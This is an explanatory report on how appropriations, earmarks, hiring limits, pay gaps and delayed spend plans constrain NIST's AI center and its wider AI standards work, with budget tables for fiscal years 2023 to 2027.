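# Budget, staffing and facility limits on NIST's capacity for AI standards work

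## What does NIST do on AI, and how is it paid for?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its laboratories still maintain the physical standards behind American units of mass, voltage and time. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) describes its mission as promoting innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. That mission does not include regulation. NIST does not license AI products or fine their makers, and it has no general power to order a developer to do anything.

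On artificial intelligence, NIST measures, advises and brings people together. It does so with a small budget, a workforce that shrank in 2025 and laboratories that are partly in disrepair. These limits may partly explain why NIST only advises, but the law and the wishes of elected officials also favor an advisory role, and separating the three influences takes some care.

### Testing, advising and drafting

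Measurement is the AI work closest to NIST's origins. Its staff test AI models on sets of tasks and report the results. In April 2026, for example, they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone may download. They also study whether such tests are sound. NIST AI 800-3, a recent paper, argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyze their results. If an AI model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, for instance, its 80 percent score is only an estimate of how it would do on questions of that kind in general, and many published evaluations leave out the margin of error.

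NIST also publishes voluntary guidance. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which describes how an organization might govern its use of AI and identify, measure and act on the risks. NIST usually releases a draft for public comment and then revises it. One draft, on how to evaluate "uplift" (how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it), is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

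The remaining work takes place largely outside the agency. In the United States private bodies write most technical standards, through committees of company engineers, academics and officials who argue over a text until they reach broad agreement. NIST staff take part in these committees without controlling them. The product is a voluntary consensus standard, which binds nobody unless a law or a contract adopts it. Because committees are slow, NIST has started to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a standards body can take as its starting point. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), a task group in NIST's consortium of outside organizations is working on a zero draft about AI testing. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates private standards work in the country.)

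### The AI center and its three names

Much of the public attention to NIST's AI work goes to the unit that tests the most advanced models. Its name has changed twice, so this report calls it "the AI center".

| From | Name | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | The Biden administration set it up within NIST |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized it |
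| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" |

The 2025 change removed "safety" from the center's name but left the center where it was (NIST, 2025). The 2026 change was mostly to vocabulary. Trump signed the order on September 29, and by October 12 the new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so a "super intelligence system" in a NIST document of late 2026 can be an ordinary program. Usage is still uneven. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI". NIST's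 budget papers from earlier in the year use the center's second name.

The center's tasks changed much less than its name. According to NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It develops guidelines with other parts of NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates American and foreign models, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The page also assigns it to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, published a list of the center's tasks after the 2025 reorganization that opens in nearly the same words.

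The center accounts for about a fifth of NIST's AI budget before any new increase, according to the figures in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The rest supports AI research, guidance and standards work elsewhere in the agency.

### Detailed does not mean binding

People who complain that NIST sets no "real standards" for AI may mean that its documents are too vague or that nobody has to follow them, which are separate complaints.

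Suppose NIST wants hospitals to know how often a medical chatbot gives wrong answers. It might begin by advising developers to measure their model's error rate and report it to customers. A developer could follow that advice by testing the model on ten easy questions and grading the answers leniently.

Suppose NIST writes the test out in full. The developer must draw 1,000 questions at random from a named collection and put each to the model once, in a fresh session. Two physicians grade every answer independently, and a third settles disagreements. The developer then reports the share of wrong answers with a margin of error, so 50 wrong answers would be reported as 5 percent, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. A hospital can compare results from companies that follow this procedure. But the requirements apply only to companies that choose to use the test, and ignoring it breaks no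 law.

In the third version, Congress passes an act banning the sale of any medical chatbot that gets more than 5 percent of the answers wrong on that test. The procedure is the same, but it is now a requirement. A buyer could do something similar on a smaller scale by writing the test into its contracts. NIST's AI center already has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase.

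A binding text can also be vague. A law requiring only that medical chatbots be "reasonably accurate" would apply to every seller without specifying how to measure accuracy.

To expand the sentence of advice into the full procedure, NIST needs scientists, computing power, good questions and time, all of which cost money. Making the procedure a legal duty requires somebody with the authority to impose it and to decide that 5 percent is tolerable and 6 percent is not, and a larger NIST budget would not supply that authority.

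There are at least three possible reasons why NIST convenes and advises instead of setting detailed AI requirements. Scarce resources could explain why its documents are general, few or late. The law could explain why they are voluntary, since NIST has no general power to regulate AI. Political choice could explain either pattern, because officials decide what the agency works on and whether its results become compulsory. Lutnick made his preference clear in May 2025 when, speaking about government checks on AI models, he promised that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

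Money and the law may both limit NIST's work on AI. Legislators may hesitate to give new duties to an agency that is struggling with its present ones, so a shortage of money could also be holding back the law. If money is the main constraint, more funding should lead to more precise tests, and sooner. If the main constraint is the law, NIST's advice should improve with more funding but would still not be binding.

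### From a request to a signed contract

Testing whether funding limits NIST's capacity for AI standards work requires reading federal budget figures. A single program can have several figures for the same year because they come from different stages of a long budget process. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes that process for the agency.

The US government's fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. Well before it begins, NIST sends a proposal to the Department of Commerce. The department sends its own version to the White House budget office, and the president then sends a request to Congress. Officials at both the department and the budget office align the figures with the administration's priorities, so the president's request is poor evidence of what NIST's scientists think they need.

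Congress can disregard the administration's budget request. Committees in the House and Senate each "mark up" a bill, meaning they amend and approve their own version. The two chambers then settle their differences and send a single text to the president to sign. NIST's money is in a bill that also funds NASA, the FBI and the federal prisons, and NIST's share of that bill in FY2025 was about 1.4 percent. For FY2026, the administration requested no money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that advises smaller manufacturers, but Congress gave it $175 million. The administration again requested no money for the program for FY2027, and the House version of the bill again includes $175 million.

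Congress often passes the law that funds NIST after the fiscal year has begun. President Trump signed the FY2025 act on March 15, 2025, nearly halfway through the year it covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until such an act passes, agencies normally operate on short-term extensions of the previous year's funding, which makes it hard to start anything new.

An authorization act creates a program or permits an agency to run it, and may name a sum that Congress could provide, but the money itself comes from a separate appropriation. Congress can authorize $100 million for AI testing and then appropriate $40 million, or nothing, and NIST can spend only what Congress appropriates. Headlines about an act that "gives" an agency a large sum over five years often refer to an authorization.

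Before NIST can spend an appropriation, it has to obligate the money, which means committing it through a contract, a grant or a salary. For AI work in FY2025, Congress appropriated $51.0 million and NIST obligated $38.2 million. Unused money in NIST's research account can carry over, and for FY2026 the agency planned AI obligations of $70.0 million against a new appropriation of $56.0 million. A shortfall in obligations is weak evidence that an agency had more money than it needed, because unfilled posts and appropriations that arrive as late as March also cause shortfalls.

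### Three accounts, with other people's projects in them

Congress divides NIST's regular funding among three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services pays for the laboratories, including the funding for AI, quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and basic measurement. Industrial Technology Services pays for two manufacturing programs. Construction of Research Facilities pays for building, repair and maintenance. Since Congress sets the accounts separately, an increase for the manufacturing programs does not provide money for laboratory repairs. NIST also handles money outside the three accounts, notably the large semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS program, and other agencies pay it for specific work.

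The totals for research and construction can also overstate NIST's own funding because they can include earmarks. These are sums that Congress directs to named projects outside NIST, often at the request of a member whose district will benefit. They pass through NIST's budget but don't pay for its own science. In FY2026 earmarks made up about a third of the research account and two thirds of the construction account. The research earmarks totaled $405 million and came with no NIST positions.

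Including earmarks can reverse the apparent trend in NIST's funding. The research account fell by $223 million, or 20.6 percent, between FY2024 and FY2025, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the whole reduction came from removing the previous year's earmarks. Funding for NIST's own programs stayed level before adjusting for inflation. A year later, the account's total rose steeply while the part for NIST's laboratories fell slightly. Laboratory funding is therefore the useful figure for comparing years.

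Staff numbers can also mislead, because a position is a post that NIST has authority to fill and may be empty. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each work full-time for six months make one FTE, and a vacant position adds none. NIST's AI program had 81 positions in FY2025 but only 67 FTE. NIST also plans for such a gap. Its FY2027 request includes 34 new positions for the AI center, but the budget tables list them as 25 FTE in the first year, based on a 25 percent "lapse" to allow for the time hiring takes.

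## How much does Congress give NIST, and how much goes to AI?

Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million for FY2026. The agency's laboratories received $843.9 million of that, including $56.0 million for NIST's artificial intelligence budget line. The table compares these amounts with neighboring years, in millions of dollars and without adjusting for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Total | Earmarks | Laboratory funding | AI line |
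|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,694.3 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 857.2 | – |
| 2025 | 1,157.0 | 0 | 857.2 | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 843.9 | 56.0 |
| 2027, president's request | 854.0 | 0 | 729.2 | 73.0 |
| 2027, House version | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 725.4 | – |

The FY2023 total comes from the Congressional Research Service. Gates and Szakal presented the later totals, earmarks and laboratory figures in March and June 2026. The AI line is from NIST's FY2027 budget submission. A dash means these documents have no separate figure. The rest of each total, after earmarks and laboratories, pays for the manufacturing programs and buildings.

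### Why the total is a poor guide

NIST's total funding fell by $234.3 million, or 14 percent, between FY2023 and FY2024. Congress wrote the FY2024 bills under the spending caps of the 2023 debt-ceiling agreement. Funding also fell by 8 percent at the National Science Foundation and 3 percent at NASA that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's historical figures. The totals do not show how much of NIST's drop reached its laboratories, because the FY2023 figure includes supplemental appropriations (money that Congress provides outside the regular annual bill) and does not separate earmarks. The next drop, of $303.0 million in FY2025, by contrast, consisted entirely of earmarks.

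In FY2026 NIST's total funding rose by $690.1 million, or 60 percent, to its highest level in at least a decade. Earmarks account for $663.2 million of the increase. Congress also added $40.2 million for NIST's own buildings and kept funding for the manufacturing programs flat. It cut funding for the laboratories by $13.3 million, so NIST's scientists had slightly less to work with than the year before.

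Costs also rise, so a laboratory budget that stays level in dollars, as it did from FY2024 to FY2025, pays for a little less each year. NIST calculates that running the FY2026 research programs unchanged in FY2027 would cost another $14.3 million, about 1.7 percent of laboratory funding. The largest items are $5.6 million in higher charges from the Commerce Department's central fund for shared services and $3.9 million for health insurance.

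Published figures for the same bill can also differ because some writers leave out earmarks. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which tracks science budgets, excludes them by default in *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026). News reports can therefore put the House version for FY2027 at about $1 billion, while the table above lists $1,299.8 million.

### The AI line

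The AI budget line was 5.9 percent of laboratory funding in FY2025 and 6.6 percent in FY2026. The president's FY2027 request would raise it to 10 percent, partly because the request would also cut total laboratory funding. If laboratory funding stayed at its FY2026 level, the requested $73.0 million for AI would be 8.7 percent.

NIST's AI budget line grew by $5.0 million in FY2026, less than the increases for quantum science ($28.0 million) and biotechnology ($16.3 million). In their March presentation, Gates and Szakal said that NIST would protect "critical and emerging" technologies, a budget heading that covers all three fields, and spread the year's reduction over other parts of the agency. Funding for the basic measurement program, which includes NIST's physical standards and calibration services, fell by $56.8 million, or 15 percent. Some of this shift may be relabeling of existing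 work, since a physicist who builds quantum sensors could plausibly be counted under either quantum science or basic measurement.

Published figures for AI funding at NIST differ slightly in two places. Some reports on the FY2026 law give $55 million, while the agency's own table has $56.0 million, probably because Congress names a sum for AI within the research account and NIST afterwards sorts the entire account into its own program lines. The difference is under 2 percent, and NIST's figure is easier to compare across years because its table treats FY2025, FY2026 and FY2027 alike. The proposed increase for FY2027 also varies by source. Gates and Szakal give $17.0 million, measured from the $56.0 million that Congress provided, whereas the budget submission gives $16.1 million because it first raises that base to $56.9 million for inflation.

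NIST also does AI work outside this budget line. It expects to support a new institute on AI for resilient manufacturing from its manufacturing account, and its biotechnology program uses AI in its own research. The $56.0 million within the line covers research, model testing and guidance as well as drafting standards. NIST's main budget tables show all of this as a single activity, so standards work within the line receives less than $56.0 million, but the tables don't show how much less.

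### The AI money that NIST did not use

In FY2025, NIST left $12.8 million of the $51.0 million it received for AI work unobligated, a quarter of the appropriation, and had only 67 FTE for 81 positions. This suggests that difficulty hiring limited the work more than lack of money did. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, so a manager could have had funds for a scientist without permission to recruit one.

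Comparison with other programs in NIST's submission complicates that inference.

| Program, FY2025 | Appropriated ($ million) | Obligated ($ million) | Share obligated | FTE as share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 38.2 | 75% | 83% |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 60.2 | 97% | 83% |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 40.2 | 98% | 83% |
| Basic measurement | 388.8 | 396.1 | 102% | 84% |

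(A program can obligate more than 100 percent of its appropriation by using money left from earlier years.)

Staffing fell short of positions by about the same proportion in all four programs, but only AI left a large share of its money unspent. The percentages may be nearly identical because NIST applied a common rate to its programs instead of counting the people in each. If so, 67 FTE is a rough estimate of how many people worked on AI. But even if the true number was somewhat lower, salaries alone would not explain the unspent money.

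The FY2027 request puts salary and benefits for each new FTE in the AI program at about $203,000 a year. At that rate, the 14 missing FTE would have cost about $2.8 million, just over a fifth of the $12.8 million. This probably understates the vacancies' effect, because the missing scientists would also have ordered equipment and managed outside contracts. If each vacancy instead held back a full share of the AI budget, about $630,000 per position, the 14 vacancies would account for $8.8 million. Even that generous assumption leaves $4 million unexplained.

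Something more specific to AI seems to explain the rest. The full-year appropriation came in mid-March 2025, but it came equally late for quantum science and biotechnology, which used almost all of theirs. The new administration was rethinking the AI center during those months and reorganized it in June, so officials may have been reluctant to sign contracts for work that might not survive the change. They may also have saved money deliberately, because the administration was by then proposing a large cut for FY2026. The budget tables are consistent with either motive.

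For the AI line as a whole, the appropriation was not the tightest limit in FY2025. A larger appropriation would probably have increased the unspent balance before it increased the work. Hiring restrictions were part of the reason, but it appears from the numbers that NIST also had trouble committing money outside the payroll. Some teams may still have run short, because a group with its own small allocation can run out of money while funds elsewhere in the same line go unused.

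### What happened to the leftover money

NIST kept the $12.8 million. The research account as a whole carried $81.0 million into FY2026, up from $51.2 million a year earlier, which allowed the agency to plan $70.0 million of AI obligations for that year.

Leftover money is less useful than an appropriation that a manager can expect every year, because it can pay for a contract, computers or a grant but cannot safely support a permanent scientist whose salary recurs every year. NIST's plans for its critical and emerging technologies fit this pattern. Combined spending across AI, quantum science and biotechnology on services from outside the government was to rise from $8.6 million in FY2025 to $62.7 million in FY2026, then drop to $10.9 million in the FY2027 base, before any requested changes. Staff pay was to rise only from $55.6 million to $59.8 million in FY2026. AI's carried-over money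 explains only part of the planned increase in spending on services, because new appropriations for quantum science and biotechnology also contributed.

The FY2027 request of $73.0 million is 30 percent more than the FY2026 appropriation, but only 4 percent more than NIST planned to obligate in FY2026, because that plan included carryover that the submission assumes will be used up by FY2027. If NIST kept to its plan, much of the requested increase would replace the carryover with a more dependable appropriation. That could matter a good deal for hiring, even though the amount available for AI in a single year would hardly change.

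To keep to the plan, however, NIST had to obligate 83 percent more for AI than in FY2025, and it again had less than a full year to do so. Trump signed the FY2026 law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. NIST then needed approval for its spend plan, which sets out how an agency will divide its appropriation among programs. On March 27, nearly halfway through the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal listed the spend plan as under review in the executive branch. The timeline they showed on June 16 had the same entry, though it may have recorded a step already completed by then. Neither presentation gives a date for the release of the money.

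During such a review, programs can often keep spending at their old rate. New contracts and posts are harder to start, and an expanding AI program needed both. The delay therefore limits NIST's capacity in a way that doesn't appear in annual totals. NIST can do more work with $56.0 million that it can commit from October than with the same sum approved in spring.

### Cuts to NIST, with more for AI

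The administration asked Congress for deep cuts to NIST's budget two years in a row. For FY2026 it requested $707.2 million for the laboratories, $150.0 million less than in FY2025. Zhang (2025), in *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*, reported that Senate appropriators from both parties wanted near-level funding for several science agencies, and that House proposals generally fell between the Senate's figures and the administration's. The final law restored about nine tenths of the proposed laboratory cut ($136.7 million).

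For FY2027, NIST again requested less for its laboratories, $729.2 million. AI is the only program in the research account that would grow, and the whole increase would go to the AI center. The other programs would be cut by a combined $145.1 million from their inflation-adjusted levels. The cuts include $52.9 million from fundamental and applied measurement science, $29.5 million from quantum science, $20.4 million from biotechnology, $9.9 million from research on fire and disaster resilience, and $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy.

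For every dollar that the request takes from other laboratory programs, it gives AI about 11 cents. Most of the money cut would leave NIST altogether, so the administration was not mainly moving money from older sciences to AI. McKenzie (2026), in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, reported that the administration said it wanted to cut "wasteful spending" at an agency it accused of having a "radical climate agenda". The submission cites the president's AI Action Plan to justify the AI increase. The administration made a political choice about the total it requested as well as about which work to support.

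Programs that NIST describes as protected in its budget presentations can still face cuts. In June, Gates and Szakal listed quantum science and biotechnology, along with AI, among the investments that NIST would protect in FY2027. The request would cut quantum science by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent. Neither program would lose authorized positions. According to the submission, the reductions would fall on contracts, grants, supplies and equipment, leaving the same authorized workforce with less money for experiments.

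### Where the FY2027 money stands

The House version would give NIST $445.8 million more than the president requested, but none of the increase would go to the laboratories. They would receive $725.4 million, which is $3.8 million less than the request and $118.5 million less than they received for FY2026. The House total is higher because it adds $274.6 million in earmarks and keeps the $175.0 million program for smaller manufacturers.

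The House subcommittee that oversees NIST's funding approved the bill 8 to 6 on April 30. McKenzie reported that all the Republicans voted for it and all the Democrats against. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the full committee, objected that the bill "weakens our scientific competitiveness". The full committee advanced it in May, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted the House's laboratory figure and still provided $73.0 million for AI, the other laboratory programs together would have $652.4 million, down from $787.9 million in FY2026.

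Senate appropriators did not publish their draft until November, after what McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, described as a long delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives a rounded $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the bill supports. The summary does not separate earmarks from NIST's own programs. If the figure excludes earmarks, it is fairly close to the $1,183.9 million that NIST received for FY2026, also excluding earmarks. If it includes them, NIST's own programs would get less.

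As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither version. NIST was operating under a stopgap law, signed by Trump on September 2, that runs through December 11. The law funds agencies at their FY2026 rate and bars them from starting new programs unless it makes an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). At that rate, the AI line provides about $11 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. Money left from earlier years could add to this, but the proposed increase requires a full-year law or a special provision.

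Another stopgap seems likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that the administration had suggested an extension through March 31, while some Democrats preferred one ending in February. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the full-year bills before then. By the end of March, half the fiscal year would be over. If Congress then approved the AI increase, NIST would have six months to recruit for 34 new posts and commit the additional money, unless it carried some of the money into another year.

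## How was the AI center funded, and what would more money buy?

The 34 new posts in the FY2027 request are all for the AI center, which has run on about $10 million a year since Congress first funded it. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo by Robusto for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, dates the first $10 million to FY2024, when NIST was setting up the center. The center received the same amount in FY2025 and FY2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, published in July 2026. The Biden and Trump administrations have each asked Congress for a large increase in NIST's AI funding, but Congress has so far kept the center's share at about $10 million a year.

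### The FY2025 request and the FY2026 ceiling

For FY2025, NIST asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The center, which had a budget of $10 million, was to share this money with NIST's other AI programs, so its own budget would not have grown by the full amount. The request was large for the agency, almost as much as the $51.0 million that the whole AI line received that year.

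On April 23, 2024, more than 80 organizations wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees to support the request. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the five groups that led the effort, published the list of signatories. It includes Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI might escape human control. Some of these organizations agree on little else in AI policy. By the time Robusto wrote the memo, the request had more than 90 supporters.

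Senate appropriators backed the request in full. The House proposal would have given NIST $83.5 million less than it asked for across the whole agency, not only for AI. The final law kept laboratory funding flat, so NIST could pay for a large AI increase only by cutting something else. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what legislators thought of the center.

Congress was more specific about FY2026. NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and the center could have "up to" $10 million. These amounts come from the explanatory statement, which appropriators issue with each spending law to direct how agencies divide the money, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which urged House appropriators in April to fund NIST's AI work fully, describes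 the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

Congress had thus set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole and a maximum for the center. A NIST director who wanted to move another $5 million from AI research to model testing would have hit the center's maximum, even if the overall AI budget had money to spare. The center's budget was small that year both because Congress had capped it and because funds were short generally.

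NIST also received $4.3 million from the General Services Administration in FY2025 to modernize information technology. NIST lists this one-off transfer under its research account as a whole, so it can't be counted in the center's budget without further evidence.

| Sum | Fiscal year | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2024 | The center | Provided |
| $47.7 million | 2025 | Additional AI work across NIST, including the center | Requested, not provided |
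| $10 million | 2025 | The center | Provided |
| At least $55 million | 2026 | All of NIST's AI research and measurement | Provided |
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | The center's part of the $55 million | Provided |
| $27 million | 2027 | The center, including $16.05 million in new money | Requested, undecided |

### Why NIST's figures for the center differ

NIST documents give the center's existing budget as $11 million but differ on what it would have in FY2027. NIST's budget submission adds $16 million, for a total of $27 million. The slides that Gates and Szakal showed in June 2026 give a total of $28.0 million. The difference comes from the AI line's $0.947 million inflation adjustment, which only the slides count as part of the center's increase.

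The $11 million base is harder to explain, because Congress set a ceiling of $10 million and NIST gives no reason for the extra $1 million where it states the figure. NIST may have started from $10 million and assigned the AI line's entire inflation adjustment to the center. That would make the base $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million, and adding the $16.053 million for new work would give exactly $27.0 million. The $28.0 million in the slides would then count inflation twice. Alternatively, about $1 million from elsewhere in the AI line may already support the center's work. In either case, the administration wants to make the center about two and a half times as large.

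### The British comparison

The United Kingdom's similar body, the AI Security Institute, has a much larger budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The $27 million in the FY2027 request would raise the center's budget to about a third of that.

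The ratio compares one unit of an American agency with a British body that has a different range of duties. NIST also had about $46 million for AI work outside the center in FY2026, and some of that work, such as research on how to analyze test results, helps the center directly. Counting NIST's whole AI budget line would raise the American figure to $56 million, or 70 percent of the British one, but it would overstate spending on model testing because the line includes research and guidance that have little to do with testing advanced models. For model testing alone, the ratio is probably closer to one-eighth than to 70 percent.

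Even a well-matched ratio could mislead if one government counted computing or grants to outside researchers in its figure and the other paid for them from a different account. The British budget shows that another government, with a smaller AI industry to examine, has been willing to pay several times as much for this kind of work, but it doesn't establish how much the American center needs.

### What the FY2027 request would pay for

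NIST divides the requested $16.05 million between two activities. About $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models. NIST describes the second activity as promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

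The plan lists 34 posts. The center would hire five AI research scientists, four research engineers or scientists, five evaluation specialists, and two senior experts in offensive cybersecurity, who would presumably examine how much a model could help an attacker. Most of the remaining posts are for computer, data and physical scientists and IT staff. Five of the 34 are for managers, analysts and administrative support. Only one post, AI standards architect, has the word "standards" in its title.

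More money for the center would not necessarily mean more work on standards, though people often discuss its budget as if it were the budget for AI standards. More tests could eventually lead to better standards. For example, if staff learn from testing 20 models that small changes in wording cause large changes in scores, they can write a procedure that controls for wording, and a standards body could adopt it. But someone has to turn the finding into a draft and defend it through months of committee meetings, and the request adds few people to do that. Outside the center, NIST's AI programs would have about $46 million in FY2027, the same as in FY2026.

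The FY2025 request had a wider purpose. Robusto expected the $47.7 million to support guidelines for deploying advanced models and the development of consensus standards, as well as research and testing. Both administrations wanted more money for AI at NIST, but for different things, and an increase on the current terms could leave standards work largely unchanged.

Staff pay would take up less than a third of the new money in the first year.

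| Use of the requested increase, FY2027 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Salaries | 3.7 |
| Benefits | 1.4 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside the government | 2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Grants, supplies, travel and other costs | 2.1 |
| Total | 16.05 |

The table has no row for computing power, which is a large cost in testing advanced models. Payments to a cloud computing company could fall under services or miscellaneous charges, and machines bought by NIST could fall under equipment. Those three rows total $5.9 million, and it is unlikely that all of it would go to computing.

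Salaries and benefits will also take a larger share over time. The first-year figure, $5.1 million in FY2027, allows for vacancies while NIST recruits. With all 34 posts filled for a full year, salaries and benefits would cost about $6.8 million at the same rate of benefits. If the center's budget then stayed level, as it did from FY2024 to FY2026, the extra $1.7 million would have to come from contracts, equipment and the other budget lines.

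Congress has not settled any of this, and the November summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee gives no sum for the center.

### The pay gap

Ten of the 34 posts pay $169,279, 21 pay $143,913, and the three administrative posts pay $77,771. An AI research scientist would earn one of the two higher salaries, depending on grade.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts needed to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government, and said that this would take resources. FedScoop reported the exchange.

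If companies paid a qualified scientist $400,000 a year, one who joined the center instead would give up between $231,000 and $256,000 annually. Matching that salary for the 14 research scientists, research engineers and evaluation specialists in NIST's plan would cost about $3.4 million more each year, or a fifth of the requested increase. NIST could cover that by hiring fewer people or signing fewer contracts. If companies paid $1 million, matching it would cost $11.8 million more each year, and little would remain for anything else.

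At the lower of these two rates, the money would be sufficient, but the ordinary limits on government salaries would still hinder hiring. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a broad House bill on AI would let the center hire "critical technical experts" at salaries above those limits. Without that change, Congress could fund all 34 posts and the hardest to fill could still stay vacant, leaving money unspent, as a quarter of the AI line was in FY2025.

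Some specialists will accept lower pay for a year or two because they value public service or want the experience. That makes Kratsios's idea of short tours more realistic than trying to match company pay. But a center that depends on short appointments must keep recruiting and training replacements.

### Four more reports a year

NIST's one performance target for the new money is the number of evaluation reports on advanced models that the center publishes. The first two rows below are NIST's forecasts. The last row is the $16.05 million increase divided by the number of extra reports, assuming Congress provides the same increase every year.

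| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra reports | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Increase per extra report ($ million) | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Each extra report works out to $2.6 million over all five years, and $4.0 million in 2027 alone. The 2027 figure is a poor estimate of what it costs to evaluate a model, because the new staff would work for only part of that first year and some of the equipment they bought would last for several years.

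The increase would also pay for work that never becomes a public report. If the center found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might give the details only to the developer and other agencies. That finding could be the most valuable result of the year, but it would not add to the count of public reports. Reports can also take very different amounts of work. Running an existing set of questions on a new model might take days, while a first attempt to measure how well a model assists in a laboratory could take months and require volunteers.

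Dividing the center's present budget in the same way gives $2.75 million for each of the four reports expected in 2027 without the increase. By 2029 the figure would be about $2.2 million with or without it. NIST therefore expects a center with two and a half times the money to publish nearly two and a half times as many reports. This suggests that NIST estimated output with a rule of thumb, although the estimates may also reflect detailed planning that the submission leaves out.

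A target for published reports also assumes that officials will allow publication, and ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. If that continues, the center will miss the target at any level of funding. But NIST could also meet the target by issuing a dozen short reports of little use. Better measures of what the money achieved would include how soon after a model's release the center finishes testing it and how often developers fix the weaknesses the center finds. The request sets no target for standards and guidelines.

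### The authorization bill

A Commerce secretary can reorganize the center without asking Congress, as Lutnick did in 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18 to establish the center permanently in law. Four other members also sponsored it, including Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee.

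The committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the main disagreement was over how far to raise a figure that everyone who spoke about it considered low. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from FY2027 to FY2032, twice what the center had in FY2026 but $7 million less than the administration has requested for FY2027.

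Obernolte called the amount in the bill "insufficient" for the duties it gives the center and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed but that this should be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

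The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it too, again because the right number was unclear. The cap could matter as much as the money, because with $100 million and a low limit on experts, the center would have to spend most of the increase on contractors, computers and staff in ordinary posts.

Babin, too, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". But he did not want the authorization to endanger the bill's later progress, and he promised to work with its sponsors on the amount. A bill that authorizes a large sum can lose votes on the House floor even when the committee that wrote it is united.

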